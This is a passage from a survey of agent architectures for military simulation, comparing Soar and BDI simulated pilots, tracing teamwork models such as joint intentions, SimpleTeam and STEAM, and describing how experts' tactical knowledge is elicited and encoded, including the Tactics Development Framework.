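Tambe called the two models fully compatible at this level, though his mapping deliberately left out Soar's reasoning about its own impasses and the way its rules run, both of which matter for a pilot. In *Comparative analysis of frameworks for knowledge-intensive agents*, Jones and Wray (2006) likewise compared four agent frameworks using commitment and reconsideration as common terms, hoping to help researchers carry results from one framework to another.

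The clearest difference was in how many tasks a pilot could pursue at once. A PRS or dMARS agent could keep several intentions active together, as Rao and Murray's blue pilot did with its recognition plans. Soar allowed only one chain of operators. A TacAir-Soar pilot that needed to interpret an enemy's turn while moving into a firing position had to put the interpretation at the bottom of the chain for the attack. Soar treated anything lower in the chain as dependent on what was above it, so a change in the attack would wipe out the unrelated work on the enemy's turn. The TacAir-Soar team kept such tasks very short, usually one operator lasting a single decision. It regarded pursuing several tasks at once as its most troublesome requirement and was studying three alternatives in 1995, one of which would have changed Soar itself to allow several chains.

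The single chain had the advantage of preventing the agent from trying to turn left for one purpose and right for another, because Soar's decision procedure compares competing operators before selecting one. In a BDI agent with two active intentions, the programmer has to prevent that conflict.

Commitments also persist for different reasons in Soar and BDI agents. A BDI agent that breaks off an attack to defend itself can suspend the attack and later return to the step it had reached. In Soar, selecting a different operator at a high level removes the chain of operators below it. The agent can resume the attack only because the mission operator is still at the top and the state still records the target, so the rules propose the attack again. The rebuilt attack suits the new situation, whereas a suspended BDI plan may continue from a step that no longer makes sense. However, Soar can rebuild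 only from what the agent has kept in its state.

In both systems, an intention persists too long if it has no suitable condition for ending it. The aircraft that kept flying on vectors their controller had forgotten behaved much like Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent. Soar checked continually whether to end the operator, but its rules included no condition that would be met when a controller forgot the aircraft.

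In principle, the two approaches differ most when an agent lacks the knowledge it needs. A BDI agent with no applicable plan normally gives up the goal, since BDI languages have generally left out planning from scratch. *Planning in BDI agents* attributes this omission to the heavy computation that generating new plans requires. In Soar, missing knowledge produces an impasse, and the agent can use the resulting subgoal to search for an answer.

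The Soar team originally hoped to give its agent the reasons behind each tactic, as Jones, Tambe and colleagues proposed in *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators* (1993). For example, one tactic tells a fighter to gain lateral separation at a certain stage of an interception. An agent that has only this rule will not know what to do if the interception goes differently. If it also knows that the separation leaves room to come round behind the enemy, it can still get into position for a short-range shot after missing the chance of a medium-range one. The team argued that an agent with such knowledge would find good variations when something unexpected happened, so the programmer would not have to write a rule for every contingency. At the time, the agent could handle a target that flew straight and did not fight back, but could only partly handle an aggressive one.

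By 1995 the team had shifted its emphasis to giving TacAir-Soar enough knowledge to avoid long reasoning and planning, especially in the urgent parts of a fight, because every impasse used up decisions while the aircraft kept moving. The pilots still planned in some situations. When a pilot received a new target in support of ground troops, it worked out its own timing, weapons, height and method of attack from the weather, the terrain and the enemy's defences, but it chose among options that the team had described to it. In an urgent fight, the fielded pilots therefore depended on written knowledge almost as much as their BDI counterparts did, and an impasse would have helped them little without relevant rules.

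Learning was another strength of Soar, but the fielded TacAir-Soar pilots flew with it switched off. Soar learns through a mechanism called chunking. When a subgoal produces a result, Soar creates a rule that links the relevant features of the situation to that result, so the agent can skip the subgoal next time. Tambe listed chunking among the features that BDI systems appeared to lack. In 1993 the team planned for its pilots to improve with experience, but two years later it judged that using learning well in air combat would be far from simple. An earlier version did use a form of chunking to store memories of a flight, so that the agent could answer questions in a debriefing.

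With learning turned off, officers who had checked a simulated pilot's behaviour could expect it to behave the same way in the exercise. Learning also seemed less necessary because the team was modelling trained experts on routine missions. But during a week-long exercise like RoadRunner, only the human participants improved with practice.

The two groups knew little about each other's work. In 1995 the Soar team considered the Australian pilots too early in their development to judge, and Tambe later warned that both communities risked reinventing each other's ideas under different names. *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* views the overlap more favourably. It reviews four families of agent design, including PRS and Soar, and argues that they developed similar components independently, which is strong evidence that the components are useful. One such component monitors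 the surroundings so that the agent can shift its attention and priorities.

No published trial appears to have compared TacAir-Soar directly with BDI pilots. The Australian BDI agents ran on PACAUS and the American TacAir-Soar agents ran on ModSAF, for different customers, and the two groups did not report comparable results. In a fair trial, both sets of agents would fly the same aircraft in the same simulator, use tactics from the same experts, and face situations that neither team had seen. Even then, one side might win mainly because its developers had interviewed the experts better.

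## Teams and chains of command, 1991–2005

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, asked what a team has beyond the simultaneous, coordinated actions of its members. They contrasted drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate through signs and the rules of the road but are not a team, with drivers who set out together in a convoy and are. The question mattered for military simulation because pilots seldom fight alone, and simulated pilots could fail to work together even when each had sound tactics. This happened repeatedly to a company of simulated attack helicopters in the mid-1990s.

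### What holds a convoy together

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes a convoy of two cars, in which a leader drives ahead until the follower knows the way home. Suppose each driver intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If the leader realises that she doesn't know where the follower lives, she has to abandon the goal, because a rational agent does not pursue what it believes impossible. Nothing in the arrangement then stops her from speeding away. Similarly, if the follower recognises his street, he can pull over without telling her.

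Even considerate drivers can fail because each has to guess the reasons for the other's behaviour. If the leader makes an odd turn, the follower may conclude that she is lost and find his own way. If he stops with engine trouble, she may conclude that he knows the way and drive on.

Levesque and colleagues' remedy was a *joint commitment*. In a slightly simplified form, a team is jointly committed to a goal when:

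1. The members mutually believe that they have not yet achieved it. Mutual belief means that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone else believes it, and so on.
2. They mutually believe that they all want to achieve it.
3. Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, each member either works towards it or, having privately found out that it is finished, tries to make the whole team aware of this.

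Under the definition, a member who privately learns that the goal is impossible stops pursuing it, but the last condition requires that member to inform the team. A simpler rule, that everyone must keep the goal until the whole team agrees to drop it, would be inconsistent, because that member would have to go on pursuing a goal it knew was impossible.

A *joint intention* is a joint commitment to carry out an action while mutually believing, throughout, that the team is doing it. If one driver is following another to find his way home, a joint intention requires him to signal when he recognises his street, and the leader assumes he is still behind her until he does. Suspecting that the other has left is not enough reason for either driver to leave. It is reasonable for each to continue because the other can be counted on to say if the effort has become pointless. Cohen and Levesque described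 team members as accepting some overhead so that they can share the work in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

The theory assumes that members can always get a message through eventually. For cases where they can't, Levesque and colleagues suggested an escape clause, such as an expiry date on the commitment. In combat, the only member who knows that a task has failed may have just been shot down, so a simulated team also needs a way to notice that a member has gone silent.

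### Writing the plan for the whole team

The Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne took a more direct route by programming the team as a whole. In 1993 Gil Tidhar, who also worked on Australia's fighter simulation, SWARMM, wrote a preliminary report on "team oriented programming", in which the programmer writes one plan from the group's viewpoint and software divides it among the members. *Planned team activity* (1994), by Kinny, Sonenberg, Tidhar and colleagues, set out a language for such joint plans and described how agents could form a team with the right skills and synchronise their actions as they carried out the plan. *Flying Together*, by Tidhar, Heinze and Selvestrel, took the same approach to teams for air missions.

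Hodgson, Rönnquist and Busetta (1999), in *Specification of Coordinated Agent Behavior*, brought the approach to the commercial system JACK as an extension called SimpleTeam. In plain words, a platoon and a plan for two platoons look like this:

```
team: platoon
    needs 1 radio operator, 6 soldiers (all different), 1 medic

team plan: attack from both flanks
    at the same time:  platoon A moves to the left flank
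                       platoon B moves to the right flank
    then, at the same time:  A attacks the centre
                             B attacks the centre
```

The team definition specifies roles instead of individuals, and any agent that has declared itself able to perform a role can fill it. Only the six soldier roles must be filled by different agents, so six versatile soldiers could fill all eight roles. The team plan gives each platoon a goal, and the platoon chooses how to achieve it.

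The programmer also specifies what success means for steps that run in parallel. Under one setting, the flank movement fails as soon as either platoon fails, and the other platoon receives a notification. Under another, the movement can fail only after both platoons finish. Other settings require only one of them to succeed. The programmer must decide in advance whether platoon A should keep moving when platoon B gets stuck in a minefield.

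Every team in SimpleTeam has its own coordinating agent, which handles all communication and decisions about joint activity. This agent can also represent members who are not simulated individually. For some studies it is enough to know where a platoon moved and what share of its soldiers it lost, and the same team plan can drive either this coarse simulation or one that models each soldier.

This arrangement avoids the convoy's misunderstandings because one agent holds the plan and receives everyone's messages, but it also makes the simulated platoon unrealistically robust. The coordinator is not one of the soldiers, so the platoon can go on coordinating perfectly after its commander dies, unless the programmer adds the effects of that loss. SimpleTeam keeps team knowledge in a store that members can consult by sending messages, instead of giving them mutual beliefs. This seems adequate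 for comparing two plans of attack, but weaker for studying what happens when units lose contact.

### Breakdowns in a helicopter company

After early work on individual pilots in TacAir-Soar, Tambe's group at the University of Southern California built a company of up to eight simulated attack helicopters, each flown by a separate copy of Soar. In a typical mission, the company flies to a holding area and waits while one or two scouts check the battle position. The rest then move up behind a ridge, rise to fire missiles, drop out of sight and return to base. According to *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield*, the company took about ten work-years to develop, even with much of the TacAir-Soar software to build on. One person acting as battalion commander could run three companies, or 18 to 24 helicopters.

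At first the programmers handled cooperation with special plans, such as one that tells a scout to report when it has finished. This worked with two or three simulated pilots and few enemies. As the teams grew and human pilots began to specify more complex missions, the helicopter company's teamwork broke down in unforeseen ways. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) lists nine examples from demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. In one of them, a scout was the only helicopter to reach the holding area. It checked the battle position anyway, then waited indefinitely for the rest of the company, which no longer existed.

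The group tried adding more special plans, but it could write each one only after seeing the failure it was meant to prevent, and new failures kept appearing. Tambe then wrote STEAM (a Shell for Teamwork), a set of general rules based on joint intentions that each pilot has in addition to its knowledge of flying and fighting. The table shows how STEAM dealt with seven of the nine breakdowns.

| What went wrong | How STEAM handles it |
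|---|---|
| The commander finished fighting and flew home alone | A pilot may end a team activity only by telling the team |
| One pilot processed its orders early and left without the others | Nobody starts until all have confirmed |
| A scout hit a hillside, and the company waited for ever for its report | The company recognises that the scouting has failed and goes home |
| The orders named no scout, and the company waited for ever | Another group in the company takes the role |
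| A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour | The pilot must report that the reason for the detour has gone |
| Everyone ran out of ammunition, and nobody concluded that the mission was over | The attack counts as impossible once no member can take part |
| Radio interference wiped out a company commander's opening message | The leader repeats the message if nobody answers in time |

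STEAM marks some of Soar's operators as *team operators*, which belong to the whole company or a named part of it. To start one, the leader broadcasts a request and the others confirm in turn. The joint intention exists only after they have all confirmed. Each pilot keeps its own copy of a "team state", which records what the team mutually believes, and only a change to that state can end a team operator.

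Suppose a pilot sees enemy tanks on the way home. The tanks meet a condition that makes the current flight plan impossible, and the team state does not yet include them, so the pilot announces that the flight plan is over instead of evading the tanks on its own. The programmer has also declared that the next activity, evasion, needs the tanks' position, so the message includes their coordinates.

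The missing scout cannot report its own crash, so this case needs a different mechanism. For each team operator, the programmer states how the members' roles combine. An AND combination requires every role, while an OR combination lets the activity continue as long as one member performs. One role may also depend on another, as when everyone in a formation follows the lead aircraft. When a pilot agent sees a helicopter go down, it uses these relations to work out whether the team's activity is still possible.

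### A company loses its leader

An invented company of six shows how these relations can represent a chain of command.

```
company
    pair A: aircraft 1 and 2    scouts; aircraft 1 leads the formation
    pair B: aircraft 3 and 4    attackers
    pair C: aircraft 5 and 6    attackers

fly in formation     every aircraft depends on the leader
scout the position   needs scouts AND (pair B OR pair C)
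if no repair works   return to base
```

Aircraft 1 crashes on the way out. The formation cannot continue because everyone depended on that aircraft, so the survivors form a joint intention to repair the plan. Each pilot agent works out which aircraft are able to lead and whether they already have duties the team cannot spare. Several could take over, so the programmer has supplied an order of succession to prevent two from volunteering at once. Aircraft 2, the next in order, announces that it is taking over and gives up its old place, and the company continues.

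At the holding area, aircraft 2 goes forward to scout and an enemy missile hits it. Pair A is gone, and scouting needs both scouts and attackers. Pair B can scout and pair C can supply the attackers, so pair B's leader announces that B will do the scouting, and the mission continues. If the enemy then shoots down pair B as well, pair C can scout, but STEAM's rules exclude it because it is the only attacking force left. No repair is possible, so the company abandons the mission and returns to base.

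The programmer's single line about who must be present for the scouting covers all 64 combinations of lost and surviving aircraft. If one survivor is enough for a pair to do its job, the company continues in 54 of them, goes home in nine, and has no survivors in one. Some of the 54 decisions to continue are foolish. With only aircraft 2 and 6 remaining, the rules would send one to scout and keep the other to attack a column of tanks, where a human commander would almost certainly turn back. The programmer can prevent this by adding a minimum strength for the company, but must first anticipate the problem.

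### Messages and reuse

Constant confirmation takes up computing time and can reveal a team's position. Tambe therefore had each pilot weigh a message before sending it. Let *p* be the probability that teammates do not already know a fact, *M* the cost of the confusion if they don't, and *C* the cost of sending. If the team gains *B* from ending an activity properly, speaking is worth *B* − *C* and silence is worth *B* − *pM* on average. The pilot speaks when

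*pM* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a message costs 1 and there is a one in ten chance that a teammate has missed something. Passing a landmark in clear weather might have *M* = 5, so *pM* is 0.5 and the pilot stays silent. Missing a group of tanks might have *M* = 100, so *pM* is 10 and the pilot speaks. STEAM used only "low", "medium" and "high" for these quantities, and the programmers set the costs. Silence is compatible with the theory of joint intentions, which requires members to work towards mutual belief but not to send a message when everyone can see the same thing.

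Tambe compared this "balanced" team with a "cautious" one that always communicated and a "reckless" one that hardly did. The cautious team sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages for the same mission, and with more than six helicopters the simulation could no longer keep up with real time. The reckless attack company got stuck on the way to the battle position. In a second type of mission, where escort helicopters protected troop transports, the reckless team succeeded with one or two messages but failed when the transports arrived late at the meeting point. Balanced pilots also began to announce landmarks when visibility was poor. The comparison shows that the rule adapts sensibly, but always communicating and hardly communicating are easy baselines to beat. The reckless team's success with the transports suggests that the balanced team still communicated more than it needed to.

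Tambe's evidence that STEAM can be reused is strong for similar missions and weaker for different ones. In the attack company, 283 of each pilot's 1,575 rules belonged to STEAM. The transport mission used all 283, and the programmers wrote no new rules for coordination. In simulated robot soccer, the players used only 110. They often could not tell when a teammate had failed, for example by missing a pass, so the rules for noticing and repairing failures lacked the information they needed. Soccer is the more demanding test of reuse, because the attack and transport missions both used helicopters in the same simulator.

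Tambe estimated that reproducing STEAM's behaviour with special-purpose plans would have required at least 51 operators just to start and end the attack company's 17 team activities, and probably hundreds if the operators also had to choose when to stay silent. STEAM also made tactics easier to change. When experts decided that the company should evade enemy vehicles instead of flying over them, the programmers only had to write the evasive manoeuvres and add one condition for ending the flight plan, because STEAM handled the coordination.

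### Commanders that planned

STEAM helped a company carry out its orders, but the orders could go out of date. In *Flexible Group Behavior* (2000), Hill, Gratch and Rosenbloom found that their simulated pilots could fail to recognise when new information made a later part of the mission impossible. Like most BDI agents, the pilots chose each step when they reached it and did not store how later steps depended on earlier ones.

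Hill and colleagues built commander agents that planned. One commanded a helicopter battalion, and others commanded its three attack companies and the company that supplied fuel and ammunition. The battalion commander drew up a plan and sent it to the company commanders as a standard military order. Each company commander worked out the details and reported back. The battalion commander checked the results for conflicts before the pilots received their orders.

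Each task in a commander's plan has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which it brings about. For example, a helicopter company may need fuel at its assembly area to fly to its battle position and attack, while the supply company plans to move that fuel to headquarters. A commander that holds both plans can compare their effects and preconditions and find the conflict before the helicopter company runs short of fuel.

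A library of team plans could contain separate plans to check for missing fuel, missing ammunition and late artillery support. The commander used one comparison for all of them, which is its clearest advantage over a library. It could also change part of a plan and keep the rest. For example, it would record that it had chosen a fast column because it expected no enemy on the route. If a scout then reported an enemy there, it could reconsider that choice and pick a slower, safer formation.

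A commander agent that detects a conflict between plans must still decide whose plan should change. An early commander watched a neighbouring company fly towards a previously undetected enemy unit and did nothing, because it could not reason about another unit's plans. Hill and colleagues added "social stances" to control how a commander handles such conflicts. A commander with a *helpful* stance looks for a solution that suits both sides, and with this stance a commander did warn its neighbour. A commander with an *authoritarian* stance changes a subordinate's plan. Under a *deferential* stance, a subordinate may alter the details it has added to its orders, but only its superior can change the orders themselves. Other stances covered enemies, selfish neighbours and units that ignored one another.

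The test results are mixed. In STOW-97, a large American exercise, an early version took part in three attacks that had to be replanned at the last minute because the enemy was not where the planners expected. By the official count, the attacks destroyed 82 enemy vehicles and other units, and three helicopters were lost. These results are weak evidence about the later design, because Hill and colleagues added continuous replanning and social stances only afterwards. In hundreds of later scenarios, the missions usually succeeded when the enemy was roughly where the commander had predicted, and in one case a commander rerouted its company around newly reported air defences. Hill and colleagues say the number of such repairs was still limited because encoding the knowledge took so long.

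In one scenario, a scout spotted a few tanks near the battle position but missed the main enemy force. The company commander assumed that these tanks were the whole target, destroyed them and returned home. Replanning could not help because nothing in the commander's picture of the battle was inconsistent with its plan. It did not know that a small group of tanks probably has a larger one behind it. People had also written the tasks, their preconditions and the ways of breaking them down, so the commander could build new sequences of tasks but could not invent a new kind of task.

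BDI programmers also added planning at the command level. *JACK Intelligent Agents* (Howden, Rönnquist and colleagues, 2001) describes a system under development for allocating the Australian Army's surveillance equipment and patrols. It had one JACK agent for each unit in the chain of command. Each agent listed ways its own unit could answer the commander's requests for information and combined them with subordinate units' suggestions. The top agent then assembled several complete plans, rejecting any that required one patrol to be in two places at once or spread a unit too widely. A human commander chose among them, a sensible safeguard because, as Howden and colleagues acknowledged, a programmed evaluation would always miss something about the actual situation.

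Human commanders often give subordinates only their intent, as Wood and Zaientz (2004) point out in *Using Intelligent Agents to Control Teams of Robotic or Simulated Entities*. An experienced subordinate turns that intent into a plan, but this step is very difficult for software. Wood and Zaientz worked on agents that would act as a staff between an officer and a group of robots, and wanted them to ask for clarification or offer options when an order was ambiguous. In a later trial, US Army officers completed a simulated urban mission with a staff of such agents and mostly asked for more automation, though some wanted more control. Wood, Zaientz and Lickteig (2006) note in *Cooperative Interface Agents for Networked Command, Control, and Communications* that the simulation was relatively simple and that they had deliberately limited the difficulty of the tasks.

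### Can teamwork be added afterwards?

Tambe agreed with the computer scientist Barbara Grosz that teamwork "cannot be patched on" to finished agents and must be part of their original design. The helicopter company's early history supports this if patching on means writing a special plan for each kind of cooperation. Hill and colleagues' commanders also support it. The pilots had STEAM's teamwork rules but the commanders did not, and the pilots' rules did not prevent failures at the command level. More than once, a company waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed, a failure Tambe had already listed among the breakdowns of 1995 and 1996.

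STEAM's developers added it to existing Soar pilots as a set of rules and conventions for writing operators, and SimpleTeam extended JACK without changing its core. The helicopter programmers still had to go back through the pilots' knowledge to mark which activities belonged to the team, state how the roles combined and list the conditions for giving up. This was possible because goals and plans were already explicit in Soar and JACK. The teamwork rules would have had little to attach to in a Fortran program with tactics scattered through the code.

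Grosz's claim therefore seems too strong about when the work must happen. It holds up better as a claim about what the underlying agents need, which includes explicit joint activities and some way to perceive what teammates are doing. The soccer players had the joint activities but could not perceive enough of what their teammates were doing. Even good foundations leave a problem of foresight, because no designer can anticipate every state an agent may find itself in, as Kaminka, Tambe and Hopper argued in *The Role of Agent-Modeling in Agent Robustness* (1998). By 1999, Tambe's group was also considering teams of agents that different organisations had built for different platforms, where nobody could design teamwork in from the start. Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues described these teams in *Toward Team-Oriented Programming*, adopting the Australian label.

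## Turning a pilot's knowledge into plans, 1992–2019

Programmers wrote the plans for these simulated pilots, crews and commanders, but the tactics had to come from people who had flown or commanded, whom defence laboratories call subject-matter experts. The programmers usually began with manuals, which gave them the vocabulary and the standard procedures. They then interviewed experts to learn when and why a pilot would depart from the manual, and could sometimes watch them at work. They wrote a first version of the plans, ran it in front of an expert, and revised it in response to the criticism.

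The TacAir-Soar team, which started in 1992, drew on doctrine and interviews with pilots, but it still needed the criticism. Jones admits that what seemed obvious to the team was often wrong. In one case, the simulated aircraft committed to an intercept sooner than a real pilot would have. This happened because identifying a contact was simpler in the simulation than in the air, not because of the intercept tactic itself. The agents never spent the time a real crew needs to find out whom it is about to attack.

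An expert watching the screen sees only that the aircraft turn too soon. The programmers could add a fixed delay, which would look right in the fights the expert watched but wrong in fights where identification was unusually easy or hard. Modelling identification properly takes more work and requires knowledge that the programmers may not have thought to ask the expert about.

Published accounts of the large military systems contain little about how their builders obtained this knowledge. Norling (2008), in *What Should the Agent Know?*, complained that reports on systems such as TacAir-Soar and SWARMM, the Australian fighter simulation, concentrated on the application and its success. Her own method is much better documented, although she developed it with players of a computer game.

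### Beliefs and goals in a pilot's own words

A pilot explaining a manoeuvre might say, "I thought he'd lost sight of me, and I wanted to get behind him before he looked again." A programmer can write down the belief and the goal in that sentence almost as they stand. Philosophers call this everyday way of explaining behaviour folk psychology, and the BDI model came from it. Adam and Gaudou's 2016 survey, *BDI agents in social simulations*, repeats Norling's argument that the similarity between the model and experts' own explanations made it easier to capture their knowledge, represent it and find errors in it. Finding errors may be the most useful of these, because a pilot who reads that the agent believed it was unseen can object that nobody would believe that with the sun behind the other aircraft.

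The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on the experience of people who build BDI agents. Norling's project had support from Agent Oriented Software, the firm that sold the BDI language JACK. Norling also warned that a shared vocabulary does not make the interviews easy, because a casual conversation is not enough to get what a program needs.

She borrowed her interview technique from cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out why people act as they do. In one of the two she used, the interviewer outlines the task and then asks standard questions about expertise. In the other, the critical decision method, the interviewer goes over an unusual incident with an expert several times to establish what the expert noticed and how it led to a decision.

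Her experts played Quake 2, a game in which players collect weapons on a three-dimensional map and try to kill one another. She chose it because skilled players were easy to find and it offered a rich world for testing the agents.

1. *Watch the experts.* Three volunteers played a tournament, which revealed that one of them lacked the expertise the later stages required. Norling noted that watching may cost too much in some military settings, and the interviewer must then prepare from manuals.
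2. *Draw an outline.* The first interview asked whether the game had distinct phases, what the player's goals were in each and which goals came first. Norling turned the answers into a diagram for the player to approve.
3. *Fill in each phase.* Some questions probed expertise, such as what makes a good sniping spot. Others posed a hypothetical situation, such as hearing a fight nearby without being able to see it. The player also recalled incidents that had been unusual or had gone especially well.
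4. *Analyse the transcript.* Norling marked the goals, the plans and the things about which the player held beliefs.
5. *Return with the gaps.* The analysis produced new questions, and the cycle continued until she had enough for a model.

One player explained that the sound of a lift gives away someone riding in it, so other players can throw grenades into the shaft. A quick player can exploit this by starting the lift empty, running round to the top and shooting whoever is throwing the grenades. This exchange gave Norling the basis of two plans and a list of the beliefs an agent would need about sounds and the positions of lifts. She also had new questions about whether the player simply assumes that someone will be waiting at the top, and how the player chooses a route if several lead there in time.

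The answers to questions like these become context conditions. Without them, the agent would know how to perform a lift but not when to try one, and would probably start lifts that help no one.

### Below the level of words

Norling's players talked about moving to a doorway or firing into a lift shaft, but the game needed key presses and mouse movements. To carry out such actions, the players constantly made small corrections without thinking, guided by the picture on the screen. She questioned them only down to the level of detail they used naturally and had other software handle the finer detail. For anything an expert does unconsciously, she advised using other sources, such as published data on human perception and performance. DSTO's simulated pilots divided the work similarly, with the agents choosing manoeuvres and the older Fortran model flying them.

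Unconscious skill includes judgment as well as manual control. *Accelerating the Acquisition of Intuitive Decision-Making through Expertise-Based Training (XBT)* (Fadde, 2013) describes experts who size up changing situations quickly and largely unconsciously, so their decisions can seem intuitive even to themselves. A pilot who senses that an opponent is about to turn may honestly report a reason that occurred to him afterwards. The programmer will then write a plan based on that reason, and the plan will trigger at the wrong moments.

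Research on how experts decide suggests why the standard BDI account is incomplete. In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein (1993) described a "recognition-primed" model in which a person recognises a situation as typical, recognises a typical response to it, and then evaluates that response by imagining how it would go. The first two steps resemble a BDI agent matching an event and a context condition to a plan. The third has no counterpart in the ordinary interpreter, which adopts an applicable plan without first simulating its outcome. A pilot might imagine the usual turn, see that it would end over a missile battery, and change it before starting, whereas a BDI agent checks for the battery only if the plan's author included it in the context condition.

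"Typical" is also hard to express as a true-or-false test. An experienced pilot can find a situation almost typical and become wary because of the part that does not fit. In 2000 Norling and two colleagues proposed ways of combining recognition-primed decisions with BDI agents and reported preliminary experiments.

Her other addition concerned variation between people, and in the same person from day to day. A plan library gives every pilot who uses it the same competence at all times. *Towards supporting psychologically plausible variability in agent-based human modelling* (Norling and Ritter, 2004) described the first steps towards CoJACK, a version of JACK with parameters that adjust how an agent reasons and acts. Varying them could produce a range of individuals, or one individual under changing internal and external conditions. This adds no tactics to the library, but it makes an agent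 slower or more error-prone in a controlled way, which is useful for an analyst who wants to know whether a tactic still works when the crew is tired. Norling and Ritter concluded that designers of other systems would also want to represent a body, its interaction with its surroundings and the passage of time.

### The Tactics Development Framework

Even after a good interview, the results must be translated accurately into code that other people can read. Australian analysts of submarine warfare had trouble with this, which led Evertsz and colleagues at RMIT University in Melbourne, working with DSTO, to design the Tactics Development Framework (TDF). TDF adds a set of diagrams between the expert's account and the JACK program, so that the expert can correct the analyst's reading of a tactic early.

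The analyst starts by describing a mission on a form with spaces for known risks and opportunities. In a fictional example, one risk is that more enemy submarines may be lying in wait, and one opportunity is that an enemy in a hurry will be easier to detect. The analyst then adds "storylines" until they cover the different ways the mission could unfold. In one, the crew detects a torpedo, estimates its bearing and distance, launches countermeasures and evades. Storylines serve much the same purpose as Norling's hypothetical questions, because each new one tends to reveal a goal that the tactics must handle.

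Next the analyst arranges the goals in a tree. The tree for an incoming torpedo looks like this in words:

```
handle incoming torpedo
   (suspend if the torpedo goes off course; resume if it returns)
   try in order until one works:
     A. evade                    only if no countermeasures remain
     B. deploy countermeasures   launch two jammers and, at the same time, a decoy
        then evade
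```

A submarine with a full stock skips A and follows B. It launches the jammers and the decoy together, then evades once both launches have succeeded. If the torpedo veers away, the submarine suspends the whole goal and resumes it if the torpedo comes back.

Suppose the submarine has one jammer left and no decoys. It does not meet the condition for A, because a countermeasure remains. Under B it cannot launch a pair of jammers or a decoy, so the deployment fails, and evasion follows only a successful deployment. Unless someone has written further plans for launching what is left, the submarine never reaches the evasion step. The omission itself matters little, because the published tree is a short illustration and the real tactics are secret. But a submariner could find it in the diagram within a minute or two, and would be much less likely to find it in several pages of JACK code.

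The framework also has a standard form for describing a whole tactic, so that analysts can find and reuse it. The entries for escaping a torpedo without countermeasures include these:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Escape the torpedo |
| Trigger | The crew detects an incoming torpedo |
| Context | No countermeasures remain |
| Solution | Flee, perhaps after firing a torpedo back along the bearing; hide behind undersea terrain if possible |
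| Information required | Chart of the seabed, the torpedo's bearing and origin, own speed and position |
| Source | The doctrine manual from which the analyst drafted the tactic |

Two further fields record what must stay true while the tactic runs and what will have changed when it ends. If one tactic requires the submarine to stay submerged and another ends with it on the surface, an analyst who wants to merge them can see the conflict in the forms. The conflict could be harder to find in code, where the order to surface might be several plans deep.

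Evertsz and colleagues compared TDF with the Unified Modeling Language (UML), the general software-design notation that the analysts had been using. They randomly split ten postgraduate and senior computer science students who knew UML well into two equal groups. Each group studied a design for an uncrewed aircraft that had to find and photograph a convoy while coping with no-fly zones, low cloud, a fuel shortage and an incoming missile. One group had TDF diagrams and a 15-minute introduction to the notation, and the other had UML diagrams. Both then answered 15 multiple-choice questions about what the aircraft would do in specific situations, with the diagrams in front of them.

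The TDF group answered 82.4 per cent of the questions correctly and the UML group 66.4 per cent, a difference of about two and a half questions. The difference was statistically significant on a one-tailed test, and both groups took between 13 and 14 minutes. Evertsz and colleagues think a more complex design would have widened the gap, since a UML diagram has to show every possible interruption and they had limited the interruptions to two.

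The difference is striking for so small a study, and the students' familiarity with UML should have favoured UML. But each group had only five people, and TDF's inventors ran the comparison. The questions tested whether readers understood a design, not whether it captured what an expert would do, and none of the readers was a pilot or a submariner. The submarine analysts tried TDF on some of their simulations and expected it to be very useful, but secrecy prevented its developers from seeing the resulting models.

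### Could pilots do without the programmer?

Experts who can read the diagrams might also be able to draw them, and a pilot could then change an opponent's tactics without waiting for a programmer. DSTO had wanted something like this since the early 1990s, when its prototype let analysts alter a tactic by adding steps to a diagram. *Practical Modelling of Dynamic Decision Making* (2019), by Evertsz, Thangarajah and Ly, extended TDF to cover interviewing experts and modelling teams, with diagrams intended to be intuitive to people who know the domain but not the software.

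The TDF tool generates only a skeleton of JACK code with marked areas, and a programmer adds the rest outside them. Much of the rest is detail that a pilot would never think to mention, such as what counts as a lost contact or how to calculate a firing position. The diagrams also follow BDI rules that an expert has to learn. For example, when a box fails, the whole plan fails and the agent looks for another plan, whereas in a flow chart the reader would expect an arrow showing what happens next.

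The existing alternative for trainers was often a script tied to one simulator. In *Using Agent-Based Tactics Models to Control Virtual Actors in VBS3*, Evertsz, Thangarajah and Ambukovski criticise such scripts as limited in behaviour and hard to debug or reuse. They connected TDF to VBS3, a simulator for training soldiers, so that the same tactics could in principle drive actors on different platforms. A later account of the method, *A framework for modelling tactical decision-making in autonomous systems*, is also intended for people who build autonomous systems.

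Another approach reduces the expert's share of the work. *Tailoring a Cognitive Model for Situation Awareness using Machine Learning* (2015) proposes automating the search for the most effective model of a fighter pilot's simulated opponent, because testing many candidates requires long sessions with different experts. Researchers have since gone further by using language models to write the plans. In either case, someone must still judge the result, and that usually requires an expert.

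### Disagreement, rare events and old tactics

Two of Norling's players gave almost the same outline of the game, and the diagrams of their phases differed only slightly in timing. Both also said they would leave a fight when their health was low, but one meant below about 60 per cent and the other below about 25 per cent. If she had interviewed only the first player and assumed that the second meant the same, the second player's agent would have been badly wrong.

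An agent that retreats at 42.5 per cent, the average of the two players' thresholds, plays like neither of them. It might well play worse than both, since each threshold presumably suits the rest of that player's style. Norling observed that players with completely different styles could score about equally. Building two agents is safer, and SWARMM's design allowed this by giving each simulated pilot its own plan libraries. An analyst who has time for only one expert captures that expert's style and may mistake it for doctrine.

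In *Eliciting Knowledge from Military Ground Navigators*, Peterson, Stine and Darken (2000) used the critical decision method with military personnel who navigate across country, starting with a group and then interviewing individuals. They produced an inventory of the cues navigators use, which is close to a list of the beliefs an agent would need. The paper also discusses the difficulty of reaching participants, a problem that limits how many experts an analyst can interview.

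Rare events are a harder problem than access. The critical decision method asks for unusual incidents, so it brings out more than a manual does, but it can only collect incidents that somebody remembers. Nobody had foreseen, for instance, that a controller might forget a TacAir-Soar aircraft. To cover such a case, the interviewer has to invent the situation and ask about it. Norling accepted that she could not cover every hypothetical case, and hoped that an agent with the player's reasoning would behave realistically in cases she had not explored. That hope is reasonable when a new case combines familiar beliefs and goals in a new way, but it fails when the case involves something the interviews never mentioned.

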